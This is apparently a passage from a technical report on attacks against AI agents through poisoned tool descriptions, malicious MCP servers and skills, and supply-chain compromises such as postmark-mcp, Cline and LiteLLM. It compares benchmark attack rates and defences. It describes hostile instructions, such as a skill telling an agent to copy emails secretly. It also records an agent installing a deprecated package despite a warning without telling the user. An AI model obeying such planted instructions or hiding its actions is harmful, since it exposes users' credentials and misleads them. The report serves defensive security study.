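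Several of these rates are based on very little variety in the attacks. Parameter binding had one scenario, which the researchers repeated across all the models and set-ups, so 51.9% measures how well one text worked. An attack that used unusual Unicode encoding also had only one scenario, and it failed in all 209 scored tests. That is mildly reassuring about hidden characters, but another encoding might work better. Four scenarios referred to technical features such as streaming or live changes to the tool list without using them, so their rates measure how often models believed a claim about the feature, not whether the feature is exploitable.

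An attack can also succeed often because its goal is trivial. In MCP Security Bench, the most successful single attack added an unnecessary input to a tool and worked in 76.5% of cases on average. The input asked for the name of the language model, which is not very sensitive. The attack shows that models readily fill in whatever a tool requests, the same weakness that HiddenLayer used to extract conversations. But it raises the benchmark's average success rate without representing much harm.

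Hostile instructions in tool descriptions succeeded in 20.2% of the benchmark's cases on average, but the rate varied widely between models. Six of the ten models obeyed in fewer than 5% of cases, whereas GPT-5 obeyed in 49% and Claude 4 Sonnet in 67%. Testing a model against one kind of hostile text reveals little about how it handles another. When a tool's result was disguised as a new message from the user, GPT-5 obeyed in only 0.3% of cases, while GPT-4o-mini obeyed in 92%, despite obeying only 3% of the instructions in tool descriptions.

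In tests by Syed and Yasaei, nine of the ten models obeyed poisoned tool descriptions more often than poisoned tool results. The agent-trained models obeyed in 53% of the description cases and 7% of the result cases. Syed and Yasaei infer that models treat a tool's description as instructions and its output as data. But the two sets of cases differed in wording and number, so the gap may partly reflect which attacks the researchers wrote.

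The same study shows that how often models obey poisoned tools depends on the benchmark. Syed and Yasaei ran their ten models on their own tool-poisoning cases and on 379 cases from MCPTox. The models obeyed in 16% to 73% of the study's own cases but only 2% to 21% of the MCPTox cases. The study's cases used plainly named tools and conspicuous targets, while MCPTox used real tools with realistic names. The models ranked in a moderately similar order on both sets, so these tests are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a particular agent will fall for an attack.

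### The software around the model

Shaikh and Montaruli examined the frameworks' code and found that none checks tool descriptions for hostile instructions. Nine of the 12 set-ups, including the one without a framework, had average attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. A single model's rate could still vary noticeably between frameworks. For Llama 4 Maverick, the gap among these nine set-ups reached 36.5 percentage points.

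The other three frameworks stood out for reasons unrelated to deliberate defences. Pydantic AI's rate was only 16.6% because it refuses to load two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the malicious tool had copied a legitimate tool's name, so 250 tests ended before the model saw anything, and the researchers scored them as resisted. Without those tests, its rate would be 25%, about the same as the rest.

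AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because its software seldom completed the outgoing request that an attack needed. The model still wrote the hostile call, and different settings might allow the request to complete. Shaikh and Montaruli therefore advise against treating AG2 as secure.

The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, in which the model writes Python code to call its tools. Tool descriptions reach the model as documentation within that code. The researchers suspect that safety training based on the usual tool format does not carry over well to this one, but they did not isolate the cause.

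Other evidence suggests that the surrounding software matters less than the model. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites the study *Safety Under Scaffolding*, in which such software accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in results.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues the opposite, that the choice of client "matters more than model choice". Huang and colleagues tried four poisoning attacks on seven finished products, such as Claude Desktop and Cursor, and found that five did not check tool descriptions before use. The products responded differently even when they ran the same model. But six of the seven ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study could not compare the effect of changing the product with that of changing the model.

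The two sets of findings are compatible. A framework mostly passes text between the tools and the model, and its users must add their own protections. A finished product may include approval screens and other checks, which can stop a tool call after the model has obeyed.

### What a simple scanner would catch

Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner to find out whether frameworks could easily do better. When a server connects, the scanner checks its tool descriptions for encoded text, phrases that resemble instructions, and lengths over 500 characters. These checks take little computation because they do not need a language model.

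The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios, all through its check for instruction-like phrases. In some of the 25 it missed, the hostile text was outside the description, where a description scanner cannot find it. In the rest, the text did not match the scanner's patterns.

The researchers also ran it on 125 harmless descriptions from ten servers, and it flagged nine (7.2%). Six of the nine only recommended another tool from the same server, which is often useful advice for a model. At that rate, a user with 20 harmless tools would see one or two false alarms on average. Because poisoned tools are presumably much rarer than harmless ones, most warnings would be false, and users might learn to dismiss them.

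## Malicious code inside a tool

Malicious code in a tool can steal from the user even when the tool's description is honest. Neither the model nor a scanner that reads only descriptions will detect it. The attacker needs the model to call the tool, which it will readily do if the tool is useful.

### How the theft works

Suppose the stranger who wrote the weather tool wants the developer's cloud key. The developer asks about the weather in New York, and the model calls get_weather as usual. The tool runs with the developer's access to the laptop. It first searches for .env files, reads the one in the project folder and sends its contents to the attacker. Then it fetches the forecast and returns "72°F, partly cloudy".

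The answer is correct, and the theft leaves no trace in the context because the host adds only what the tool returns. If the host requires approval, the approval screen accurately shows a request for New York's weather. Resistance to prompt injection doesn't help either, because nothing in the model's context is hostile. Claude Fable 5, which almost never followed instructions in a poisoned description in the Dynatrace tests, would call this tool like any other.

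The same code could alter the notes database, or read the conversation if the host saves it in a file the code can access. Malicious code in a local server may run without a tool call, because the server's program starts when the host launches it.

Plenty of ordinary malware is a program that someone tricked the user into running, so Hu and colleagues draw too sharp a contrast between malicious tools and traditional malware, which they describe as exploiting flaws in a system to run unauthorised code. Malicious tools are new in that the agent decides when to run the code, and may run it many times a day. The machine also holds new things to steal or corrupt, such as the agent's memory. A tool's legitimate work can resemble theft. For example, a legitimate tool for a cloud service has to read a key and send it over the internet, so security software can't treat either action as proof of an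 attack.

### Thirteen hostile behaviours

In *MalTool*, Hu and colleagues list 13 things that hostile code in a tool might do. They group them by the three properties that security engineers traditionally try to protect:

| Property | Hostile behaviours |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality (private data stays private) | Sending the tool's inputs to the attacker; saving those inputs in a local file for later theft; sending local files to the attacker; credential harvesting; credential abuse |
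| Integrity (data and programs stay correct) | Database injection; deleting files; deleting database records; downloading a hostile program |
| Availability (the agent stays usable) | Overloading the main processor; overloading the graphics processor; delaying the tool's response; encrypting files |

Credential harvesting means finding and reading .env files. In the study's tests, an attack counted as successful once the tool had read a planted .env file. A real thief would also need a way to send the contents out.

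Credential abuse means using a stolen key, for example to send a paid service so many requests that the victim runs out of quota or receives a large bill. The tool can do this from the victim's machine. Blocking traffic to the attacker's address would not stop this, because the requests go to a service the victim uses.

In database injection, a tool's code poisons data by writing a record directly into the agent's memory or knowledge base, without having to persuade the model to save it. The weather tool could add a note saying that the company's depot has moved, and the assistant might rely on it weeks later. The test only required a tool to add one row, containing a name and an age, to a small test database. This confirms that code can write to a database it has access to, but doesn't show that the record would mislead an agent.

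### Generating malicious tools for cents

Hu and colleagues also had language models write the code for malicious tools, to test whether attackers could produce them in bulk. A checking program ran each candidate in a controlled environment and rejected it if it failed to do the intended harm or was too similar to earlier ones. After a rejection, the model tried again until a candidate passed. The tools had to differ because a scanner that recognises one will also recognise close copies.

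The researchers collected 100 tools for each behaviour, or 1,300 in all. The average cost per tool ranged from 1.3 cents with GPT-4o to 3.3 cents with Claude Opus 4.6. Safety training only slightly increased the number of attempts needed. Models that still had it averaged 2.9 per tool, compared with 2.5 for open models whose safety training had been weakened or removed.

These figures cover only the writing of the code, and an attacker must still get people to install it. Most of the behaviours are simple enough for a competent programmer to write by hand, so the models mainly add speed and variety.

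People are more likely to keep a tool that does something useful. Hu and colleagues therefore collected 10,573 real tools from three public directories and embedded malicious code in 5,727 of them, one behaviour per tool. They ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and every one still did its advertised job while carrying out the attack. The remaining 4,846 tools served as harmless examples for testing scanners.

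### What the scanners caught

The study tested six scanners. VirusTotal checks files with many antivirus programs. Bandit and Semgrep search source code for insecure or suspicious patterns. The other three, from Tencent, Cisco and Ant Group, use language models and are designed for agent tools. Hu and colleagues also scored a combined scanner, which flags a tool if any of the six does.

The table shows how many of the standalone malicious tools each scanner missed for three of the behaviours. The last column gives the share of harmless code repositories that it flagged, which varied with the kind of tool:

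| Scanner | Credential harvesting missed | Credential abuse missed | Database injection missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 11% | 15% | 10% | 51–82% |
| Semgrep | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8–27% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 51% | 34% | 75% | 22–47% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 97% | 1% | 100% | 0–2% |
| Ant Group MCPScan | 84% | 49% | 100% | 26–59% |
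| Combined | 8% | 0% | 10% | 51–82% |

VirusTotal missed all 1,300 standalone tools and caught only four of the 1,300 altered tools that the researchers sampled. Antivirus programs are best at detecting known malicious code, and this code was new.

The three scanners built for agent tools missed most or all of the database injection, perhaps partly because of how it was tested. Many legitimate tools write to databases, and adding a row with someone's name and age looks harmless. A record containing hostile instructions might be easier to detect, but the study did not include one.

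The combined scanner looks much better, missing 10% of the standalone injection tools and 3% of the altered ones. Almost all of that success comes from Bandit, which also flags at least half of the harmless repositories in every category, so it would catch many malicious tools even if it couldn't distinguish them from harmless ones.

This problem also affects the results for the altered tools. Ant Group's scanner caught none of the standalone injection tools but 32% of the altered ones, about the rate at which it flags harmless repositories. In many cases it was probably flagging the original code. Hu and colleagues accept this as one explanation, and suggest that hostile code may also be easier to detect among unrelated code.

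The combined scanner had the highest overall accuracy, 81.4%. But the test set contained about six malicious tools for every harmless repository, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored about 86%. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the harmless tools that the combined scanner had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

### ClawHavoc

Attackers were already distributing malicious skills in early 2026, mostly by a cruder method. In *ClawHavoc* (2026), the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the self-hosted AI assistant OpenClaw. Koi judged 341 malicious and traced 335 of those to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

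The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools, automatic updaters and other popular utilities. Each had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that listed another program the user supposedly had to install for the skill to work. On Windows, that program was a trojan that recorded keystrokes. On a Mac, the instructions led to Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys, Telegram sessions, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

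Three more skills, from a separate campaign, used a fake login tool in the same way. In total, 338 of the 341 skills relied on someone running an installer, and the other three carried out the attack in their own code.

Two of those three offered a working search of a prediction market. A command hidden among hundreds of lines of ordinary code gave the attacker remote control of the computer whenever someone searched. Koi suggests that the attacker put the command there because reviewers tend to focus on what a program does at installation.

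The third, called rankaj, closely matches the running example. It posed as a weather tool, read the .env file where OpenClaw keeps its credentials, and sent the contents to a web address.

Whether a skill contains hostile code or installs it from elsewhere affects which defences can help. A sandbox around the skill's own scripts might have stopped rankaj, but it would not stop a command that the user pasted into the terminal herself. Koi quotes instructions addressed to the user. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, VirusTotal found skills containing instructions for the agent to download and run the malware. Both routes are plausible, because the agent receives a skill's text as instructions and OpenClaw can run commands. None of these reports separates the infections started by users from those started by agents.

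Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* covers a separate investigation by the researcher Paul McCarty, who found 386 malicious skills on ClawHub. One publisher's skills had almost 7,000 downloads, but this doesn't establish the number of victims, because not everyone who downloads a skill follows its instructions and download counts are easy to fake. Another researcher had already inflated the count of his own demonstration skill to show that this would attract real users.

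ClawHub made all this easy because it let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish a skill, as The Hacker News reported. The marketplace has since added automatic scanning and a way to report skills. The tactic also seems to have spread to other agents. Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* (2026) reported in November that fake skills and plugins were targeting developers who use Anthropic's coding agent. Gizchina is a small consumer-technology site, so its report is weak evidence by itself.

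### The copied Oura server

Attackers have used MCP servers in a similar way. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a malicious copy of a server that gives AI assistants access to sleep and health data from the Oura Ring, a wearable tracker. An engineer at OpenAI built the original. Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents, attributes the copy to SmartLoader, an operation that previously hid malware in pirated software.

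The attackers spent months making the copy look trustworthy. They first used at least five GitHub accounts, which Straiker considers fake, to publish clean copies of the project. They then published the malicious version from a new account and listed the earlier accounts as contributors. Finally, they submitted it to MCP Market, a public directory, where it appeared next to legitimate servers. It was still listed there when The Hacker News covered the case.

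A developer who read the source code would have found nothing wrong, because it matched the original. The malware was in the release archive, the packaged version that people download, which had one additional file, a heavily disguised script. When a user launched the package, the script installed SmartLoader's software, which then installed an information stealer called StealC.

StealC steals saved browser passwords, login cookies, Discord tokens, cryptocurrency wallets, SSH keys, API credentials and session tokens for cloud services. A stolen cookie or session token can let the thief into an account without the password if the user is already logged in.

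Here too, the user started the infection, and the model never had to call a tool. The malware also set up scheduled tasks to keep itself running, with names that imitated an audio driver. Uninstalling the MCP server would not remove these tasks. Straiker says the campaign exposed thousands of developers and users but gives no count of infected machines.

Both campaigns delivered ordinary stealers disguised as agent tools. These stealers were less specific to agents than the tools in MalTool, but they took far more than a .env file. The campaigns suggest that attackers have not needed subtle code, because people who want a new tool will often run whatever is in its instructions.

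### How common malicious skills are

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most careful measurement in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two public directories, skills.rest and skillsmp, and confirmed that 157 (0.16%) were malicious.

They counted a skill as malicious if it did something like stealing credentials, running code from elsewhere or manipulating the agent, and if its design pointed to deliberate abuse rather than a mistake. To find such skills, they first searched all the instructions and scripts for suspicious patterns, using a language model to help with the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.

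The researchers then ran every candidate in a sandbox containing fake API and SSH keys, and recorded its network traffic and use of files. Two researchers independently examined the 762 skills that had done something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside address. They confirmed a skill only if both considered it at least probably malicious. Most of the 605 they rejected were legitimate tools with security-related functions, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

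The maintainers of the directories later removed all 157. This supports the findings, though maintainers may remove a reported skill without investigating it closely.

The true number is probably higher. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern never reached the sandbox, and the skills tested there ran for at most 60 seconds. Liu and colleagues checked a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed and classed 1.9% of the sample as missed attacks. If the same rate held for all the unconfirmed candidates, there would be about 80 more malicious skills. Another 93.2% of the sample contained what they call dormant triggers, code that did not activate during the test. If all of that code were hostile, about 4% of the whole collection would be malicious. The study does not show that it was, and harmless code can also fail to activate during a test.

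Counts from ClawHub are much higher:

| Count | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, two directories, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi, ClawHub, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |

Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

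These figures come from different places. The directories that Liu and colleagues studied mostly index code that people have published on GitHub for their own reasons. ClawHub accepted direct uploads when OpenClaw had suddenly become popular, and a single account published more than 300 malicious skills. Koi checked its findings by hand but did not publish formal criteria for calling a skill malicious. The lack of criteria matters less here because nearly all the skills Koi listed used the same trick.

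One prolific attacker can also distort a large sample. A single publisher released 85 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. The publisher made each of the 85 imitate a different brand and promised that the user's credentials were "never transmitted", but the skill installed a program from the attacker's server. Without that publisher, the share of listed skills confirmed as malicious would fall to 0.07%. This share is therefore a poor measure of a user's risk, which depends on which skills people install.

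Some higher figures count potentially risky skills, whether or not they are malicious. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found potentially risky patterns in 26.1% of skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that a skill can have dangerous abilities without any hostile intent. For example, a backup tool that can read every file is risky if an attacker gains control of it, even when its author is honest.

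The low rate of malicious skills makes scanning harder. MalTool's combined scanner flagged about two thirds of the harmless repositories. At the rate that Liu and colleagues found, a directory of 100,000 skills would contain about 160 malicious ones. If the scanner flagged the same share of harmless skills there, it would flag roughly 66,000 of them.

### What malicious skills do

In the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, the hostile content was mostly in the text. Of 632 separate problems, 84.2% were in the SKILL.md file and 8.5% in executable code. But text and code often work together. One skill copied a legitimate skill for making presentations almost exactly, but added three lines to the instructions that told the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to the attacker.

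Most of the malicious skills were designed to steal data. Of the 157 skills, 110 ran code from a remote source without trying to override the agent's instructions, and many of these also collected credentials. Only 16 overrode the agent's instructions without running remote code. One of these contained an instruction to copy every email to the attacker and not to mention it.

A few attacks targeted the agent's own software. One skill redirected all requests for Claude to a server the attacker controlled. This server would receive every prompt and document the agent sent to the model, which ordinary tool code would not.

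Later samples show a similar mix. Of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite that the user or agent had to install. The study attributes this uniformity to a few large campaigns. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), the two most common goals among 82 skills with a harmless cover story were stealing credentials and installing malware (34 skills).

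A single survey can also miss skills that become malicious afterwards. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes cloned skills to which attackers later added credential-stealing code.

No comparable measurement shows how many MCP servers are malicious. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reviews earlier surveys, which mainly counted servers with security flaws. One found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 servers, and another identified 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 directory entries. A flaw may let an attacker in, but it does not mean that the server's author is malicious. Research on deliberately malicious servers has relied largely on examples the researchers built. According to *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), this research found that such servers take few resources to create and are hard to detect. The Oura case confirms that real attackers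 use malicious servers, but it does not show how often they do.

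## Tools that turn hostile after they are trusted

Checking a tool covers only the version checked. The developer in the delivery-scheduling example could read every line of the weather tool's code before installing it and still be running different code a month later. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, in which a system checks something and relies on it later, giving an attacker time to change it in between. When the tool's own author makes the change, people often call it a rug pull.

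How the change reaches the developer depends on where the tool runs. A remote server's author can edit its code or descriptions at any time, and the developer gets no update to inspect or refuse. A local server usually comes from a package registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. According to Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP*, hosts start most JavaScript servers with npx, a command that downloads a package and runs it. Unless the host's configuration specifies a version, npx can fetch a newer release than the one the developer checked.

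An attacker can also turn a trusted tool hostile without its author's involvement by taking over the author's account, compromising another package that the tool relies on, or replacing a document that the agent fetches while it works.

### An author who changes the tool

Postmark is a service that companies use to send emails such as invoices and password resets. In September 2025, an npm package called postmark-mcp offered agents a way to send email through it. Koi, the company that later audited ClawHub, found that the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every email, so the developer received a copy without the other recipients seeing it.

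The agent could not have noticed the address, because the tool's code added it after the model had written an ordinary call. Password-reset emails among the copies would have worked as credentials, because anyone who opens the link in time can take over the account.

Koi describes the developer as a real person with a respectable GitHub profile who betrayed his users after months of good service. Postmark calls him an impostor who used its name, and notes that it had never published its MCP server on npm. Koi also found that he had copied the code from Postmark's official repository. The dates fit Postmark's account better. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the first upload to 15 September and the hostile version to 17 September, so the package was clean for about two days. The developer may have planned the theft from the start,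 but either way, a reviewer who read version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong.

Nobody knows how many emails the developer received. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day, assuming that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT counted 1,643 downloads in total. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed could still send him emails. The public record of the malicious version, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September, nine days after the release.

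### The skills.sh campaign

An attacker used the same approach on a larger scale in July 2026, with skills copied from Paperclip, a popular AI tool. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign from the attacker's public activity. On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name similar to Paperclip's and copied the whole project into it. By 5 July clean copies of Paperclip's skills were on skills.sh, a public directory owned by the cloud company Vercel. On 11 July the attacker added a hostile setup guide to the copies. The listings kept their names and their install counts from when they were clean.

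The attacker exploited the way agents load skills in stages. The main files described real tasks and referred the agent to the setup guide only when Paperclip needed installing, so someone who read just the main file would not have seen the hostile command. The guide presented the attacker's copy of Paperclip as the only supported one and steered agents away from the genuine package. It also told them to download and run a script from the attacker's server. On a Mac or Linux machine, the script searched 127 places for SSH keys, cloud credentials, .env files, package-publishing tokens and the settings of AI coding tools, and sent whatever it found to the attacker.

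By 2 August the directory showed more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills, but Zenity Labs does not know the number of victims. One person could install several of the skills, or the same one repeatedly, and the total includes installs from before the skills turned hostile. Theft also required an agent to follow the setup guide or run the attacker's version of Paperclip. Some of the count may be automated or fake, since the directory already showed 2,264 installs for one skill on 5 July, three days after the attacker created the project.

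The attacker also published two Python packages containing similar malware. Researchers spotted one on PyPI in under two hours and the other within an hour. The hostile skills stayed up for three weeks and repeatedly appeared on the directory's trending list. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but users have to delete installed copies themselves. TechRadar adds that Zenity found hundreds of empty package names that someone had apparently reserved for later attacks.

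### Attackers who take over a publisher's account

Publishing a package on npm requires a credential, often a token stored in the project's automated release system. Anyone who steals that token can publish under the project's name, and users will receive the new version as an ordinary update.

This happened in August 2025 to Nx, a system that developers use to build software. Attackers exploited a flaw in the project's GitHub automation to steal its npm token and published malicious versions of several Nx packages. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* reports that thousands of developers lost npm and GitHub tokens, SSH keys, API keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware uploaded them to public GitHub repositories, where other criminals could find them. The exposure lasted four hours according to Nx's own account, Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, and just over five according to Harel's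 *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c* (2025).

The Nx malware ran AI command-line tools to help search for secrets, though Nx itself is not an agent tool. Harel describes this as the first known case of its kind. An agent that can read a developer's files is useful to any hostile program that can start it.

In February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line version of Cline, itself a coding agent. The release was live for about eight hours on 17 February. Its only change was a command that also installed OpenClaw, a self-hosted assistant whose marketplace had recently been full of malicious skills. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

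*Post-mortem*, Cline's account by Rizwan (2026), states that nobody took user data and that OpenClaw, a legitimate project, poses no security risk. The second claim understates the risk, because OpenClaw can run commands on the machine and these users had not chosen to install it. The same token would also have let the attacker publish a credential stealer.

The token was exposed because of another agent. Cline had set up Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub and allowed it to run commands. Anyone could file a report, so an attacker could put instructions in a report's title and get the agent to carry them out. The attacker could then plant files in a cache shared with the release system, which had access to the publishing tokens.

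The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this weakness privately on 1 January, but Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed token, which still worked eight days later.

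### A compromised dependency

Most tools rely on other people's packages, which rely on further packages. Many agent products depend on LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program use models from many companies and has roughly three million downloads a day. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its release process. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and this exposed a token for publishing LiteLLM.

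The company FutureSearch discovered the attack when an engineer's machine crashed. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the engineer was running an MCP plugin in Cursor, and the plugin had brought in the new LiteLLM version as an indirect dependency. Reading the plugin's own code would not have revealed the malware.

The malicious file ran whenever any Python program started. Since it also launched a Python program, each copy started another until the machine failed. Without this mistake by the attackers, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer.

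The malware collected SSH keys, .env files, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and environment variables, then encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. On machines with access to a Kubernetes cluster (a group of computers managed together), it also read the cluster's secrets and tried to install a backdoor on every computer in the cluster.

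Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, but Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* gives about three hours, from 10:39 to 13:38 UTC. LiteLLM's own advice covers anyone who installed the package up to 16:00, so the shorter figure is not safe to rely on.

InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000 downloads of a compromised version of LiteLLM. In August, a figure of about 434,000 automated build pipelines circulated. Corgea (2026) points out that this figure is a reconstruction of where the malware could have exposed credentials, and that attackers did not necessarily use all of those credentials.

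A single compromised dependency can affect a large part of the MCP ecosystem. Stacklok describes an earlier hijack of npm packages that MCP's official TypeScript toolkit indirectly depended on, which left any server built with the toolkit potentially vulnerable. Malware can also use stolen publishing tokens to spread from one project to the next. OSV's *MAL-2025-191196* (2025) records that a self-spreading program called Sha1-Hulud reached Browserbase's MCP server package in November 2025.

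### A web page that changes after the review

A tool can turn hostile without any change to its files if it sends the agent to a page that someone else controls. The security company AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with brand-landingpage, a skill for building a web page with Google's Stitch design tool.

AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, GitHub's public mark of approval. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, which made the skill look popular too. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

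The skill instructed the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a link and to treat that documentation as the "ground truth". It also told the agent to install whatever was missing and avoid bothering the user with technical details. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) found no malicious line in the file, and an honest developer might write the same instructions for a new and changing product. The only thing wrong was the link's address, which belonged to AIR, not Google.

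At first the link led to the genuine documentation, and the skill passed every scanner AIR tried. After people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a criminal's version could have read any file the agent could reach.

AIR claims to have reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The Hacker News (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed the figure and that AIR was about to launch its own managed marketplace for skills. There is stronger evidence for the method than for the figure. Other researchers have shown the same gap, real campaigns have used the method, and Hoppe found the skill file still online in September. The skills.sh attacker also relied on it, since the script on the attacker's server could change without any edit to the skills.

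### Old tools that nobody repairs

Tools can also become unsafe because nobody updates them. Researchers at Glow Labs, part of a security company, read transcripts of real coding sessions and found agents installing abandoned MCP servers. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* gives the example of a developer who asked for "a GitHub MCP". GitHub maintains its own server, but the agent chose an old one that Anthropic had published as a reference example. The old server's repository is archived and will get no more security updates.

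Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server. Agents from several companies made this mistake, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI. In 98% of the sessions, the model seems to have recalled the outdated name from its training. In the rest, the user had requested that package by name. These figures indicate the cause of the mistake but don't measure how often agents make it.

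Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) attributes the general problem to training data, which may contain years of tutorials and forum answers about an old tool but only a few months of announcements about its replacement. The model therefore tends to recommend the old tool, even when developers have moved on.

The abandoned packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in them, including one in a browser-control server that lets an attacker run commands. It has seen no attacks that exploit these flaws, but no fixes are coming.

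Removing the packages is difficult. npm lets an owner withdraw a package only if, among other conditions, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and the old GitHub server had 185,239. Owners can mark a package as deprecated, which produces a warning when someone installs it. In one session the agent looked up the package, received that warning, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow suggests the software around the model should block deprecated servers, but each product would have to add the check separately.

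### What pinning, hashing and signing stop

The usual defence against hostile updates is pinning, which means specifying an exact version and staying on it. Pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package for running it on a server, because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies and never received the malicious release. The pins have to cover indirect dependencies too, because a user who pins only an MCP plugin can still receive a new version of LiteLLM if the plugin depends on it.

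A second technique, hashing, detects changes to tool descriptions. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of text, and in practice any edit produces a different one. When the user approves a tool, the host can store a hash of its name, description and schema. The host recomputes the hash at each later connection, and if the result differs, it blocks the tool or asks the user to approve it again.

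The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), a 2025 proposal for extending MCP, adds digital signatures to tool definitions. The provider signs each version of a definition with a private key, and the host checks the signature with the provider's public key. A changed definition needs a new version, a new signature and new approval from the user. Signing also helps against impostors, because a host with Postmark's public key could have detected that postmark-mcp did not come from Postmark.

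| What changes | Pinned version | Hash of the description | Signed definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description of a local tool | Blocks it | Detects it | Requires new approval |
| The description of a remote tool | No effect, as the user holds no copy | Detects it | Requires new approval |
| Only the code of a local tool, as in postmark-mcp | Blocks it | Misses it | Misses it |
| A release from a hijacked account, as with Cline | Blocks it | Misses it if the description is the same | Misses it if the description is the same |
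| A dependency, as with LiteLLM | Blocks it if the pins cover dependencies | Misses it | Misses it |
| A page fetched at run time, as in AIR's test | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Pinning protects users only if the version they pin is safe. Someone who first installed a Paperclip skill from the fake project after 11 July and pinned it would have kept the hostile copy. Pinning also blocks security fixes, so a user who never updates the pinned version will eventually have the same problem as the agents that install archived servers.

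One compromise is to wait before adopting new releases. The malicious versions of Nx, Cline and LiteLLM were each live for less than nine hours, so waiting a day would have avoided all three. A day would not have been enough for postmark-mcp or the skills.sh campaign. Waiting also works only if someone else finds the malware first, as FutureSearch did by installing it.

A signature identifies who approved a text but doesn't prove that they are honest. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed his own definitions, and a thief with a provider's private key can sign anything. Signatures on the released code are more useful against hijacked accounts. Since its incident, Cline has attached a signed record to each release that links it to a particular version of the source code and run of its release system. Someone who publishes from outside that system cannot produce a valid record, but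 this helps only if the user's software checks for one.

None of these measures covers a page that an agent fetches while it works. The files in AIR's skill never changed, so its version, hash and any signature would have stayed valid after the page changed. A host could also store a hash of the page, but genuine documentation changes often, and every correction would trigger an alert. An author could instead copy the documentation into the skill, where a pin or hash would protect it, but the copy would go out of date, which the link was meant to prevent.

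## False and hostile data in results, memory and records

A tool's results are expected to change from one call to the next, so nobody can pin or hash them in advance. Suppose the weather tool forecasts heavy snow on the northern route for Friday, when the real forecast is clear. The developer's assistant moves Friday's deliveries to Monday. The false forecast contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands aimed at the model would miss it. Only a second source of weather data would expose the error.

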